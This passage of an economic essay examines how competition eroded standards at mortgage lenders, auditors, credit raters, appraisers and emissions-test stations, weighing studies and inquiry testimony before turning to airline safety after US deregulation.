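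Such a strategy can make a lender riskier than any of the rivals it copies. Suppose one rival accepts unverified incomes but requires a large down payment, another requires no down payment but verifies incomes, and a third accepts poor credit but requires both safeguards. A lender that matches all three and lets a borrower combine the exceptions will make loans that none of them would make. Countrywide's chief credit risk officer warned that its guidelines had become a "composite of the riskiest products" its competitors offered. According to Khuzami, two of the executives rejected the officer's requests to warn investors.

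Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive, had doubts too, in his case about option ARMs, which are adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the monthly interest. He told senior managers by email that these loans could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe", and told the head of Countrywide's bank to slow its growth if it could not find enough good borrowers. The bank kept growing, and so did its holdings of option ARMs. Mozilo had the power to change the growth target, but he left it in place and so chose market share.

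The executives denied the SEC's allegations and later settled without admitting wrongdoing. Lawyers for two of them said that investors had known about Countrywide's lending standards and that political pressure was behind the case, as International Business Times reported in *Countrywide's Mozilo charged with fraud*. The doubling of Countrywide's market share also doesn't show how much business the looser terms brought in.

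Large banks faced the same choice when they bought loans from other lenders. Richard Bowen, a veteran banker at Citigroup, told the FCIC that the bank decided to "hold our nose" and buy stated-income loans to stay in business.

### Washington Mutual's move to riskier loans

Losses on ordinary mortgages gave Washington Mutual, the sixth-largest US bank before 2006, little reason to abandon them. Its former chief risk officer, James Vanasek, wrote in *Statement of James G. Vanasek* (2010) that the bank lost less than a tenth of one percent on these loans from 1999 to 2003.

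In January 2005 managers nevertheless presented the board with a "Higher Risk Lending Strategy". *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* compiled the figures below from the bank's filings. They show that most of the change had already happened.

| Share of home loans made or bought | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate loans | 64% | 31% | 25% |
| Subprime, option ARM and home equity loans | 19% | 55% | 55% |

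Part of the shift would have happened anyway, because a boom in refinancing at low fixed rates was ending. But the bank also wanted higher profits. In June 2004 its chief executive, Kerry Killinger, set a target of at least 13% average growth in earnings per share. In 2005, the bank earned 1.5% of a loan's value when it sold a subprime loan, compared with 0.19% for a fixed-rate loan.

When Washington Mutual studied how to sell more option ARMs, its most profitable mortgage, it found that few customers asked for them and that many brokers thought them bad for customers. The best sales pitch was to show how much lower the monthly payment would be. Washington Mutual was also pursuing the higher prices that investors paid for risky loans, so the threat of losing customers does not fully explain why it relaxed its standards.

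Competition still affected the bank, partly through its sales staff. Vanasek testified that managers defended each loosening of standards as necessary to compete, and that loan originators constantly threatened to leave for Countrywide or another lender if the bank refused their loan applications. A strict lender could therefore lose originators as well as borrowers. In a March 2005 email to Vanasek, Killinger wrote that the housing market showed signs of a bubble and listed the bank's difficulties, including competitive pressure to reduce standards and "our need to grow the balance sheet".

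### What happened to the objections

In September 2004 Vanasek warned underwriting and appraisal staff that house prices had risen far faster than incomes. He said that if the economy stalled, low credit scores, small down payments and constant exceptions to the rules would "come back to haunt us". Colleagues nicknamed him "Dr. Doom". He tried to cap the share of high-risk loans and suspended lending on homes the owner would not live in, but doubted that these measures achieved much without support from senior management.

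Vanasek said that in 2004 he also asked Killinger to take out a full-page newspaper advertisement disavowing practices such as subprime loans with no down payment. He admitted that the bank would lose market share and some of its loan originators. He never got an answer, so nobody learned how much business the bank would have lost or whether other lenders would have followed.

Credit officers also warned the board, when it discussed the new strategy, that losses would probably lag by several years, which meant good early results would prove little. After Vanasek retired in December 2005, his successor found a risk department "isolated from the rest of the business", according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. A later chief risk officer, John McMurray, came from the same job at Countrywide, as National Mortgage News reported in *Countrywide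 Names Chief Risk Officer*. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008.

When he testified in 2010, Vanasek had an obvious reason to emphasise his earlier objections, since he had been responsible for credit risk while standards fell. The 2004 memo is better evidence than his testimony because he wrote it before house prices dropped. The evidence for the advertisement is his recollection. Killinger's testimony is less consistent with the documents. He told the Senate that the bank had put most of its plans for riskier lending on hold, but its filings show that such loans made up more than half of its home lending in both 2005 and 2006.

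Hindsight distorts even honest evidence, because warnings at a bank that failed look wise, and investigators had little reason to search the files of banks where similar warnings were not borne out. Greenspan's own concern in 2001 is an example. By April 2004 he told the same committee that the weaknesses he had cited were mild, in testimony carried by the Business Journal. A loan officer who had turned away customers in 2001 would have seen little benefit from it by then.

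The commission's members also disagreed about what their evidence meant. Wallison's *Dissenting Statement* called the majority's report a "just so story" that never explained why long-standing practices suddenly caused a worldwide crisis. Three other dissenters rejected the idea that too little regulation caused the crisis. But they agreed that risky lending by nonbank lenders had flourished under ineffective regulation and done tremendous damage, according to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011).

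### Lenders that held out

There is little evidence about lenders that refused to follow their competitors, which is the largest gap in the case that competition pushed careful firms out of the market. The inquiry reports do not show how many such lenders there were, how much business they lost or how many closed.

Wells Fargo is the best-documented case of a lender that resisted competitive pressure, though it did so only in part. John Stumpf, its chief executive, told the FCIC that the bank had declined to make option ARMs despite tough competition from Countrywide and Washington Mutual. "We did lose revenue, and we did lose volume," he said. The bank estimated that caution reduced its share of the mortgage market by two to four percent, but that figure covers all its cautious decisions, so the loss from declining option ARMs is unclear. The bank survived, but it also made many other high-risk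 mortgages, including the stated-income loans behind its 2018 settlement.

Golden West, a Californian savings bank, looked more careful than it was. It had sold option ARMs for about 25 years and kept the loans rather than selling them to investors, so it bore any losses itself. Its co-owner, Herbert Sandler, told the commission that it tested the loans against falling house prices and had the lowest losses in the industry on them. But it often didn't check borrowers' incomes, relying on the value of the house to cover any mistake. The owners sold Golden West to Wachovia, a large bank, in 2006, and losses on its loans jumped when the housing market fell.

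Golden West's long record of low losses may have encouraged less careful imitators. Countrywide and Washington Mutual sold option ARMs with lower introductory rates and payments that could jump sooner. In a September 2006 email included in the SEC's *Excerpts of E-Mails From Angelo Mozilo*, Mozilo wrote that Countrywide was "flying blind". He said the only guide to how its loans might perform was Golden West's history, which was a poor guide because Golden West had relied on borrowers' equity in their homes, while Countrywide relied on credit scores.

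### The savings and loan crisis

Two decades earlier, sound American lenders had competed with insolvent rivals. Savings and loan associations took short-term deposits and made long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and they came to owe more than their assets were worth. Regulators let many of them stay open, and insured depositors had no reason to leave.

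Edward Kane, an economist who studied deposit insurance, called these institutions zombies. He argued that they harmed sound competitors by bidding up deposit rates. Suppose a sound association earns 10% on its loans, pays depositors 8% and spends 1.5% on running costs, leaving a profit of 0.5%. If an insolvent rival that needs cash offers 9%, the sound association must either match the offer and lose 0.5% a year or lose deposits. The insolvent association can keep paying 9% for as long as regulators leave it open, because its owners have nothing more to lose.

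The argument is persuasive about the direction of the pressure but not its size. High interest rates also squeezed sound associations, so zombies cannot have caused all of their trouble.

A national commission that examined the failures in 1993 described the typical large one as an association in Texas or California, where supervision was weakest, that had grown extremely fast and put much of its money into risky ventures (quoted in Black, 2009, *The Disastrous Unexpected Consequences of Private Compensation Reforms*). It used every available accounting trick to look solvent, and investigators invariably found evidence of fraud. This suggests that competition did the most damage where supervisors allowed it to, although a collapse in oil prices also hurt Texas. The worst associations stayed open until the end of the decade, when a 1989 law overhauled the system.

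### Fraud or mistaken forecasts

William Black, a former savings and loan regulator, argues that executives in both crises used their own firms to commit fraud. The "recipe" he describes is to grow very fast, lend to people who cannot repay, borrow heavily and set aside far too little for losses. Black was deputy staff director of the 1993 commission, so its findings are not independent support for his theory.

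The recipe produces profits on paper. Suppose a lender makes loans of 100 that bring in 5 a year after funding costs but will lose 20 in the third year. If it sets aside 1 in the first year, it reports a profit of 4 and pays bonuses on it. If it set aside the full 20, it would report a loss of 15. An honest rival that earns 2 on sound loans looks badly managed by comparison. In Black's account, Gresham's dynamic spreads from one lender to the next because bonuses and reported profits put pressure on honest bankers to copy the strategy. Black (2015) adds in *Oral Testimony of William K. Black* that dishonest managers create similar pressure on accountants and appraisers.

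Others reply that most failed lenders believed their own forecasts. Black answers that a large lender has about a dozen overlapping controls against bad loans, which could not all fail for years by chance. But the controls could all fail without fraud if everyone made the same mistake. Vanasek recalled that people at Washington Mutual endlessly repeated that house prices had never fallen nationwide.

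His testimony also complicates the recipe's last ingredient. Vanasek wanted to set aside more for losses, but the outside auditor made the bank cut its $1.8 billion reserve by $500 million, because accounting practice tied reserves to recent losses. Black agrees the accounting rules were at fault, though he blames bankers and auditors for how they interpreted them.

Lenders kept many of their risky loans. At the end of 2007, option ARMs made up about 47% of the home loans that Washington Mutual still held. This seems to support the view that lenders trusted the loans, but it also fits Black's theory, in which the bank is the victim and dishonest executives would not mind leaving it with bad loans. How executives handled their own money is better evidence of what they believed. The SEC alleged that Mozilo made nearly $140 million from selling shares while aware of Countrywide's growing risks,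 which his lawyer denied.

Killinger's emails show that he saw a housing bubble in March 2005, so the chief executive did not simply believe an optimistic forecast. But his decision to keep expanding doesn't prove fraud, since competitive pressure of the kind Greenspan described would also lead a lender to expand.

To win its case against the Countrywide executives, the SEC had to prove that they knew of wrongdoing, because bad business judgment was not enough, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SEC seeks to introduce new evidence in upcoming trial of ex-Countrywide execs* (2010). Bank supervisors do not need that proof. Black concedes that they cannot tell early on whether a chief executive is dishonest or incompetent, but argues that they can stop reckless lending without knowing, because it will cause heavy losses either way.

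## Auditors, credit raters and appraisers before and after reform

Reckless lenders usually had an outside auditor's approval. Black (2015), in *Why are Top Tier Audit Failures so Common?*, writes that a top-tier audit firm gave a clean opinion on the accounts of each fraudulent savings and loan association in the 1980s. The people running these associations wanted a respected name on their accounts and looked for accountants who would cooperate. The 1993 commission on the failures concluded that "the bad professionals forced out the good".

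In most trades, competition punishes careless work because customers who notice it can go elsewhere. But a gatekeeper's verdict matters mainly to people who don't pay for it. A company pays for an audit that its investors read, and a driver pays for an emissions test that protects other people's air. If the paying customer wants a pass, a lenient gatekeeper serves them better, and competition gives them more gatekeepers to try.

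This can happen even if no gatekeeper changes its behaviour. Suppose one garage in ten will pass any car. In a town with one garage, a driver has a 10% chance of finding a lenient one. With five garages the chance is 41%, and with ten it is 65%.

Reputation works in the opposite direction. A company gains little from a good credit rating if investors know the agency gives one to everybody, so the agency has to stay strict enough for its ratings to be worth buying. But reputation restrains a gatekeeper only if the people who rely on its verdict can reject it. Investors can ignore an agency with a bad record, whereas the state accepts a certificate from any licensed garage.

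### Garages that test their own customers' cars

New York State lets private garages conduct emissions tests and fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete for tests by charging less. Most also repair cars, which is worth far more to them than the test fee. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, put the yearly cost of servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee at over $2,200, and the usual gross margin on such work at 50%. They found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

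The test reads fault records from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase those records just beforehand. The computer then shows some of its checks as incomplete. But the rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and one on newer cars, so a faulty car could still pass.

Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor helped about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed to pass.

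The effect was small, but it appeared only where competition should matter. Garages that test only fleet vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect was larger for older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate, and slight for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. Garages in their first year of testing responded most strongly to competition, perhaps because they could not attract customers with an introductory discount.

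Fleet garages also had a pass rate about four percentage points lower than garages open to the public, after adjustment for the cars' model, age and mileage. Heavier use of fleet cars may explain the gap. But the gap is nearly fifty times the effect of one extra competitor, so having to please customers at all may matter more than how many rivals a garage has.

Evidence from Chile, where the government awards concessions to inspect cars, supports this. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, by Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), studies more than 50 local inspection markets, about half of which had a single operator. Between 2013 and 2024, the government added competitors in 13 markets, which made it possible to follow the same cars and stations before and after a rival arrived.

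A new competitor raised the chance of passing the combined emissions and safety inspection by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected half as many cars. The increase was largest in markets that had previously had only one operator. Passing became easier at least six months before the newcomer opened, presumably because established stations wanted to be known as lenient by then. Similarly, American banks near the 6,000-inhabitant threshold expanded before any rival had arrived.

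Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where drivers already had several stations to choose from, and found virtually no effect. If most of the damage comes with the first rival, a study that compares garages with three competitors to garages with four will miss it, which may explain why the New York estimate is so small.

They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% in markets where a competitor entered. The rise is surprisingly large given that stations had been rejecting only a tenth of the cars, although cars at least ten years old produce over 80% of the fleet's emissions. The government mostly added operators where the number of cars was growing. That growth could itself have worsened the air, but it would not make the same car more likely to pass inspection. Traffic accidents didn't increase, possibly because drivers notice bad brakes even if their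 cars pass inspection.

Barahona and colleagues recommend having companies bid to be the only inspection operator in each local market. Bidding still limits the price, and drivers can't go to a competitor for an easier pass. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already have single operators in some form. By a rough estimate, emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be under this arrangement. Inspections became 26% faster after competitors arrived, so drivers might wait longer under a single operator, unless the time saved came from skipping checks.

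Stricter limits do not solve the problem if testers can choose the result. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to grade how likely it is to repay. Investors once paid for ratings, but the agencies had switched to charging borrowers by the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let investors share ratings for free. By 2008, Standard & Poor's charged corporate borrowers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or about $212,000 for a $500 million bond.

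Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating until Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, expanded through mergers in the late 1990s. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences between industries to test whether Moody's and Standard & Poor's changed their ratings when Fitch became a stronger rival.

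Where Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, ratings rose by an average of one step, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and adjusted for their finances, the estimate fell to one company in nine, with weaker statistical support. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which benefit most from a good rating.

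The higher ratings were also worse at separating safe companies from risky ones; otherwise they would have done little harm. They became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely as those it rated as safer to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

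Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch had grown. It therefore seems unlikely that Fitch had simply grown where defaults were hard to predict, a possibility Becker and Milbourn considered. Shopping for the most lenient agency does not explain the result either. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds even if the borrower refuses to pay, so a company can't avoid an unfavourable rating from them by going to Fitch.

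Their preferred explanation, which applies the franchise-value argument to reputation, is that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation once competition has reduced its future profits. Bad ratings can also take a long time to discover, since agencies rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the debt falls due.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, by Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), disputes the finding. It uses the same measure of competition but finds no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also adjusted for lasting differences between industries, so the disagreement is partly about statistical method. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore less secure than that from vehicle tests, where researchers could follow the same car to the same station.

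Results from other kinds of rating are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS appears to have been relatively lenient, so rivals do not always copy leniency. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which a second agency's arrival improved ratings of insurance companies, and other research in which competition improved stock analysts' work. Unlike users of credit ratings, investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and can soon see whether they were right.

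Becker and Milbourn studied only corporate ratings, so this evidence doesn't directly cover the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. Competition may have done more harm there. An agency can rate a large company from its public accounts, but it needs the issuer's data to rate a bundle of mortgages. The issuer could withhold the data from a strict agency and hire another.

Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the Senate inquiry into the crisis that managers had to justify even a small drop in market share. In October 2007, the company's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, warned its board that ratings quality had "surprisingly few friends", as quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. Issuers want high ratings, and investors who already own a bond do not want it downgraded. According to the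 same passage, unchecked competition of this kind could endanger the whole financial system. Investors were supposed to value strict ratings, so if they resist downgrades, making them pay for ratings might not be enough to fix the problem.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform after the crisis, created an SEC office to examine rating agencies every year and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to securities such as mortgage bundles, so that issuers could not choose the most lenient agency, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies. The sovereign ratings study suggests that greater regulatory pressure on agencies weakened their tendency to inflate ratings for market share, but the result may not hold for companies because governments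 are unusual customers.

### Appraisers and the 2009 code

House appraisers had little to do with investors. They valued properties for lenders, whose sales staff and brokers needed a high enough figure to complete the loan. In a petition, 11,000 appraisers accused lenders of blacklisting. Blacklisting could work even if most appraisers were honest. Black argues, in a passage quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *When Honest House Appraisers Tried to Save the World*, that a fairly small minority of compliant appraisers can supply all the inflated values that lenders want.

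Suppose a region has 100 appraisers, each able to value 200 homes a year, and only ten will comply when a lender wants a dishonest valuation. A lender that needs 2,000 valuations can get them all from those ten. A survey would show that 90% of appraisers were honest, even though none of that lender's valuations came from an honest appraiser. The other 90 lose the work, and Black expects many of them to leave the profession out of disgust or because they lost income. The departure of honest appraisers is the clearest form of Gresham's dynamic, but the petition does not show how many left.

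Black adds that federal banking agencies did nothing in response to the petition, even as thousands more appraisers signed it over seven years. Reform came after house prices had collapsed. In 2009 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted the Home Valuation Code of Conduct under an agreement with New York's attorney general. They would no longer buy a mortgage if staff who earned commission on it had helped to choose the appraiser. By then most private buyers of mortgages had disappeared, so most lenders had to follow the code. Congress wrote similar rules into the Dodd-Frank Act the following year.

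The code separated appraisers from salespeople but not from lenders. Many lenders began ordering valuations through appraisal management companies, middlemen that choose the appraiser and keep part of the fee. A lender could still drop a middleman whose valuations ended too many sales, which would put indirect pressure on appraisers. If a borrower pays $400 and the middleman keeps $150, the appraiser gets $250 for the visit, the search for comparable sales and the report. Spending longer on the work lowers the appraiser's hourly pay, so a rule that reduces the pressure to inflate values can also give appraisers more reason to rush.

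Comparing valuations before and after May 2009 would not show how well the code worked. House prices were falling, buyers of loans had become cautious, and many of the lenders that had pressed hardest for high values had closed. Any of these changes could have lowered valuations.

### Auditors before Enron

The accounting profession once avoided some of this competition by forbidding its members to bid against one another for audits. American antitrust authorities saw the rule as a way to keep prices high, and the profession dropped it in 1972. Companies could then ask several firms for bids, and a firm that planned fewer hours of checking could bid less. Neither investors nor the company's board could easily tell how much checking an audit had involved.

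Audit firms also earned more and more from consulting, which they sold to the managers whose accounts they checked. Losing a client could cost a firm much more than the audit fee. In 2000, Enron, a Texas energy company that hid much of its debt, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following June, a jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm was left.

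Several other things changed during these thirty years of price competition, so competition alone may not explain the disaster. The economist Edward Kane points to execut­ive pay in *Continuing Dangers of Disinformation in Corporate Accounting Reports* (Kane, 2003). Executives who could cash in their stock options quickly could profit by inflating results for a short time and leaving before the truth emerged.

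Kane also blames the accounting rules. Auditors had to confirm that a company had followed specified procedures, without giving an opinion on whether the resulting figures were accurate. An auditor could therefore approve misleading accounts and still follow the rules. To prove corruption, prosecutors had to link a benefit the auditor received to a particular decision, which was very difficult unless someone had kept incriminating documents or a colleague came forward.

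If clients can buy leniency, auditors should be more lenient with clients who provide more of their income. *Has SOX enhanced non-Big 4 auditors' ability to deal with client pressure* tested this among firms smaller than the four largest, using abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that neither its cash flow nor its ordinary business explains. Abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Before the 2002 reforms, the smallest auditors appeared to give in to important clients, but mid-sized auditors did not. After the reforms, neither group appeared to give in.

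That is evidence that not every auditor gives in to a client that provides much of its income and can threaten to leave. It does not settle whether low fees lead to poor audits, because a client that bargains its fee down creates a different problem by leaving the auditor with too little money to do the work. That problem was obvious in Gujarat, where a proper audit cost more than most factories paid. It is harder to see in America, where the fee seldom shows how much work the auditor should have done.

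### Inspectors for the auditors

American audit firms oversaw one another through peer review for nearly 25 years before Enron's collapse. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. It moved the power to hire and fire the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and made top executives certify the accounts personally. Kane complained that auditors still did not have to vouch for the accuracy of the figures.

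In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) report that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients each left the market after the Act. The auditors that left had avoided peer review or broken the PCAOB's rules more often than those that stayed, and reviewers had criticised them more severely. The auditors that took over their clients were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the coming year.

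This is the opposite of competitive selection for risk, because a rule made carelessness more expensive and the careless firms were the ones that left. The costs of inspection probably fell heavily on small firms whether or not they were careful, but that alone would not explain why the worse ones were more likely to leave. The extra warnings are weaker evidence, because a new auditor may be more nervous about an unfamiliar client even if the previous auditor did a good job.

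The departures also help explain the results on client pressure. *Has SOX enhanced non-Big 4 auditors' ability to deal with client pressure* attributes the low quality it found before the reforms to auditors not registered with the PCAOB. If so, much of the improvement among small firms came from a change in who was auditing. But Enron's auditor was among the largest in the world, so removing hundreds of weak small firms would not have prevented that failure.

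Inspection seems to have improved the work of firms that stayed too. Some foreign governments do not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those that audit companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it could not. Audit quality was higher where inspectors had access, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. Governments that keep out foreign inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would be.

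Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients from 55 countries that had no American listing. The PCAOB's first inspection of an auditor also improved the audits of these clients, beyond any improvement from the threat of inspection. The inspectors had no responsibility for these clients, so better habits may have spread within the audit firm.

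Inspection can also help a careful firm compete. Investors can't watch an audit, but they can find out whether a regulator has examined the auditor. Aobdia and Shroff studied whether inspection helped foreign auditors gain market share, and *PCAOB Inspections* (2016), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, reports that inspection may be good for business. If that is right, inspection changes one of the conditions that let careless firms win, because it gives customers some evidence of care that they can reward.

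The client can still dismiss an auditor that takes the inspectors' advice. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* explains that correcting a weakness is likely to raise fees and lead to more unfavourable opinions, both of which make dismissal more likely. Inspectors do not choose audits at random, so an audit firm could fix the faults they find without improving the rest of its work.

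Twelve years after the Act, inspection results were still poor. Black cites a PCAOB finding that nearly 40% of the 2013 audits it examined at the four largest American firms were deficient. He takes this as proof of a Gresham's dynamic across the profession, which goes too far. Inspectors did not choose the audits at random, so the figure cannot be used as the failure rate for all audits. An audit can also be deficient because the auditor collected too little evidence, even if the accounts turn out to be correct. But the figure shows that the exit of weak small firms had not solved the problem at the largest ones.

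### The audit inspectorate in 2026

Inspection results have recently improved at the six largest audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). The firms may be doing better audits, or the inspectors may have examined a different selection of audits.

The PCAOB is now redesigning its inspections. It approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In the plan, the PCAOB promises to find poor audits faster and to tell investors more about what inspectors discover. A new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*).

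Other changes could weaken the PCAOB's ability to act early. In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, although audits exist for investors. It has created five specialist enforcement units (*PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, Prickett, 2026), but it intends to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That makes sense for a regulator with limited money, but under such a policy an auditor who approved a mortgage lender's inadequate reserves in 2005 would have been a low priority until about 2007, when it was too late to stop the loans.

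### Who chooses, who pays, who re-checks and who bears the penalty

| Gatekeeper | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Who re-checks its work | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company auditors since 2002 | Independent directors, instead of managers | The company | PCAOB inspectors | Fines, bans and loss of registration |
| US rating agencies since 2010 | The borrower | The borrower | SEC examiners, who check procedures but do not set ratings | Fines and loss of registration |
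| US house appraisers since 2009 | The lender or a middleman, but not its sales staff | The lender, which usually charges the borrower | Lenders and buyers of loans | Loss of licence for appraisers, fines for lenders |
| New York garages | The driver | The driver, at a fixed price | State auditors | Loss of licence |
| Chilean stations with no local rival | The government, by tender | The driver, at a price set in the tender | Government inspectors | Loss of the concession |

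The Chilean results suggest that whether customers can choose their gatekeeper matters more than who pays. Drivers paid for their inspections in every market, but stations passed far fewer cars where drivers could not go to another station. Pensamiento and Valdés's laboratory audits also suggested this. By this standard, the reform of credit ratings did not fix the main problem. The appraisal code went further, and the audit reform further still, but a company's directors may also prefer an auditor who doesn't cause trouble.

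Removing choice is easier for some services than for others. Emissions tests are all much alike, so a driver loses little when the government picks the station. An auditor of a large bank needs years to learn how the business works, and a newly assigned firm might miss things the old one would have caught. A single permanent gatekeeper could also become slow or careless, since nobody can take business away from it. Chile limits this risk by making operators bid again when their concessions end.

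Re-checking can improve results even when the client still chooses the firm, as the PCAOB's inspections abroad seem to have done. It works better when someone can quickly establish the right answer. An inspector can retest a car's exhaust the same afternoon, but nobody can re-measure the chance that a company will default in fifteen years. An examiner can check whether a rating agency followed its own method, but the agency can change that method under pressure from customers.

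Penalties can also fail because regulators catch few of the firms that cheat. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its garages in 2010, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Those penalties affected under 2% of garages, although research had found that many cars in the state passed inspection when they should have failed. Barahona and colleagues point out that enforcement becomes less effective when most stations cheat in the same way, because no station's pass rate stands out. Other penalties may be too severe for a regulator to use. After Andersen collapsed, only four firms were large enough to audit most of the biggest American companies, and prosecutors who closed another would have left three.

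## Safety records of airlines, ships and nuclear plants

A bad audit can stay hidden for years, but news of a plane crash spreads within hours. If firms get away with carelessness mainly because nobody notices it, competition should do less damage in industries where failures are obvious.

### US airlines after 1978

Until 1978, a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then phased out these controls. New airlines entered, fares fell, and several well-known carriers went bankrupt. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets and enforces safety rules, kept its powers.

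Airlines had 3.5 accidents per million departures between 1979 and 1989, down from 6.5 between 1968 and 1978, although critics of deregulation had expected more crashes. *Airline Safety Soars to New Heights*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours deregulation, counts 46 fatal accidents in the 1970s, 30 in the 1990s and nine in the decade to about 2015.

Comparing average accident rates before and after deregulation makes deregulation look better than it should. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, shows that accidents per departure fell quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, when airlines bought jets and air traffic control improved, then levelled off around 1980. By the mid-1990s, the rate was well above the earlier trend. Savage still doubted that deregulation was to blame, because safety technology had barely changed since 1980. Deaths per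 passenger mile kept falling, partly because trips got longer and most of the danger comes at take-off and landing.

Savage also roughly estimated how many deaths deregulation caused and prevented. New airlines with worse safety records accounted for about 1.3 extra deaths a year, airlines in financial trouble for 2.5, and small commuter planes that replaced jets for between 5 and 8, a total of 9 to 12. Cheaper flights prevented an estimated 200 to 300 road deaths a year by drawing people out of their cars. That is a strong argument for deregulation, but it does not show that competition left airlines' own standards unchanged.

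Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines became less safe when they had less money, using data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose related each airline's accidents to its operating margin in the previous year, meaning the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. Using the previous year's margin avoids treating losses that resulted from a crash as a cause of it.

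A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate about 7% lower (3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42). The association was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to simply reflect some airlines having good managers who both make money and avoid crashes.

Smaller airlines seemed to account for most of the link between profitability and safety. Rose also examined incidents, which are hazards short of an accident. At the smallest carriers in the sample, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while the largest carriers reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Possible explanations for the difference are that the FAA watches large airlines more closely or that large airlines can borrow more easily when profits fall.

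About three-quarters of Rose's data came from before deregulation, so Savage suggests that the accident result may partly reflect richer airlines buying safer jets sooner. A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Managers who are just short of a profit target may therefore be more tempted to trim safety spending than managers who have missed it by a wide margin.

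Even if Rose is right, the effect is small compared with the long-term improvement. An airline whose margin was two standard deviations below average would have about 15% more accidents, while the industry's accident rate fell by almost half between the decades before and after deregulation.

The expected wave of crashes did not happen, and closer FAA oversight was not the reason. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, which was critical of deregulation, 10% of pilots said they were frequently pressured to fly with required equipment out of order, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. Yet no passengers died in crashes in 1980 or 1986.

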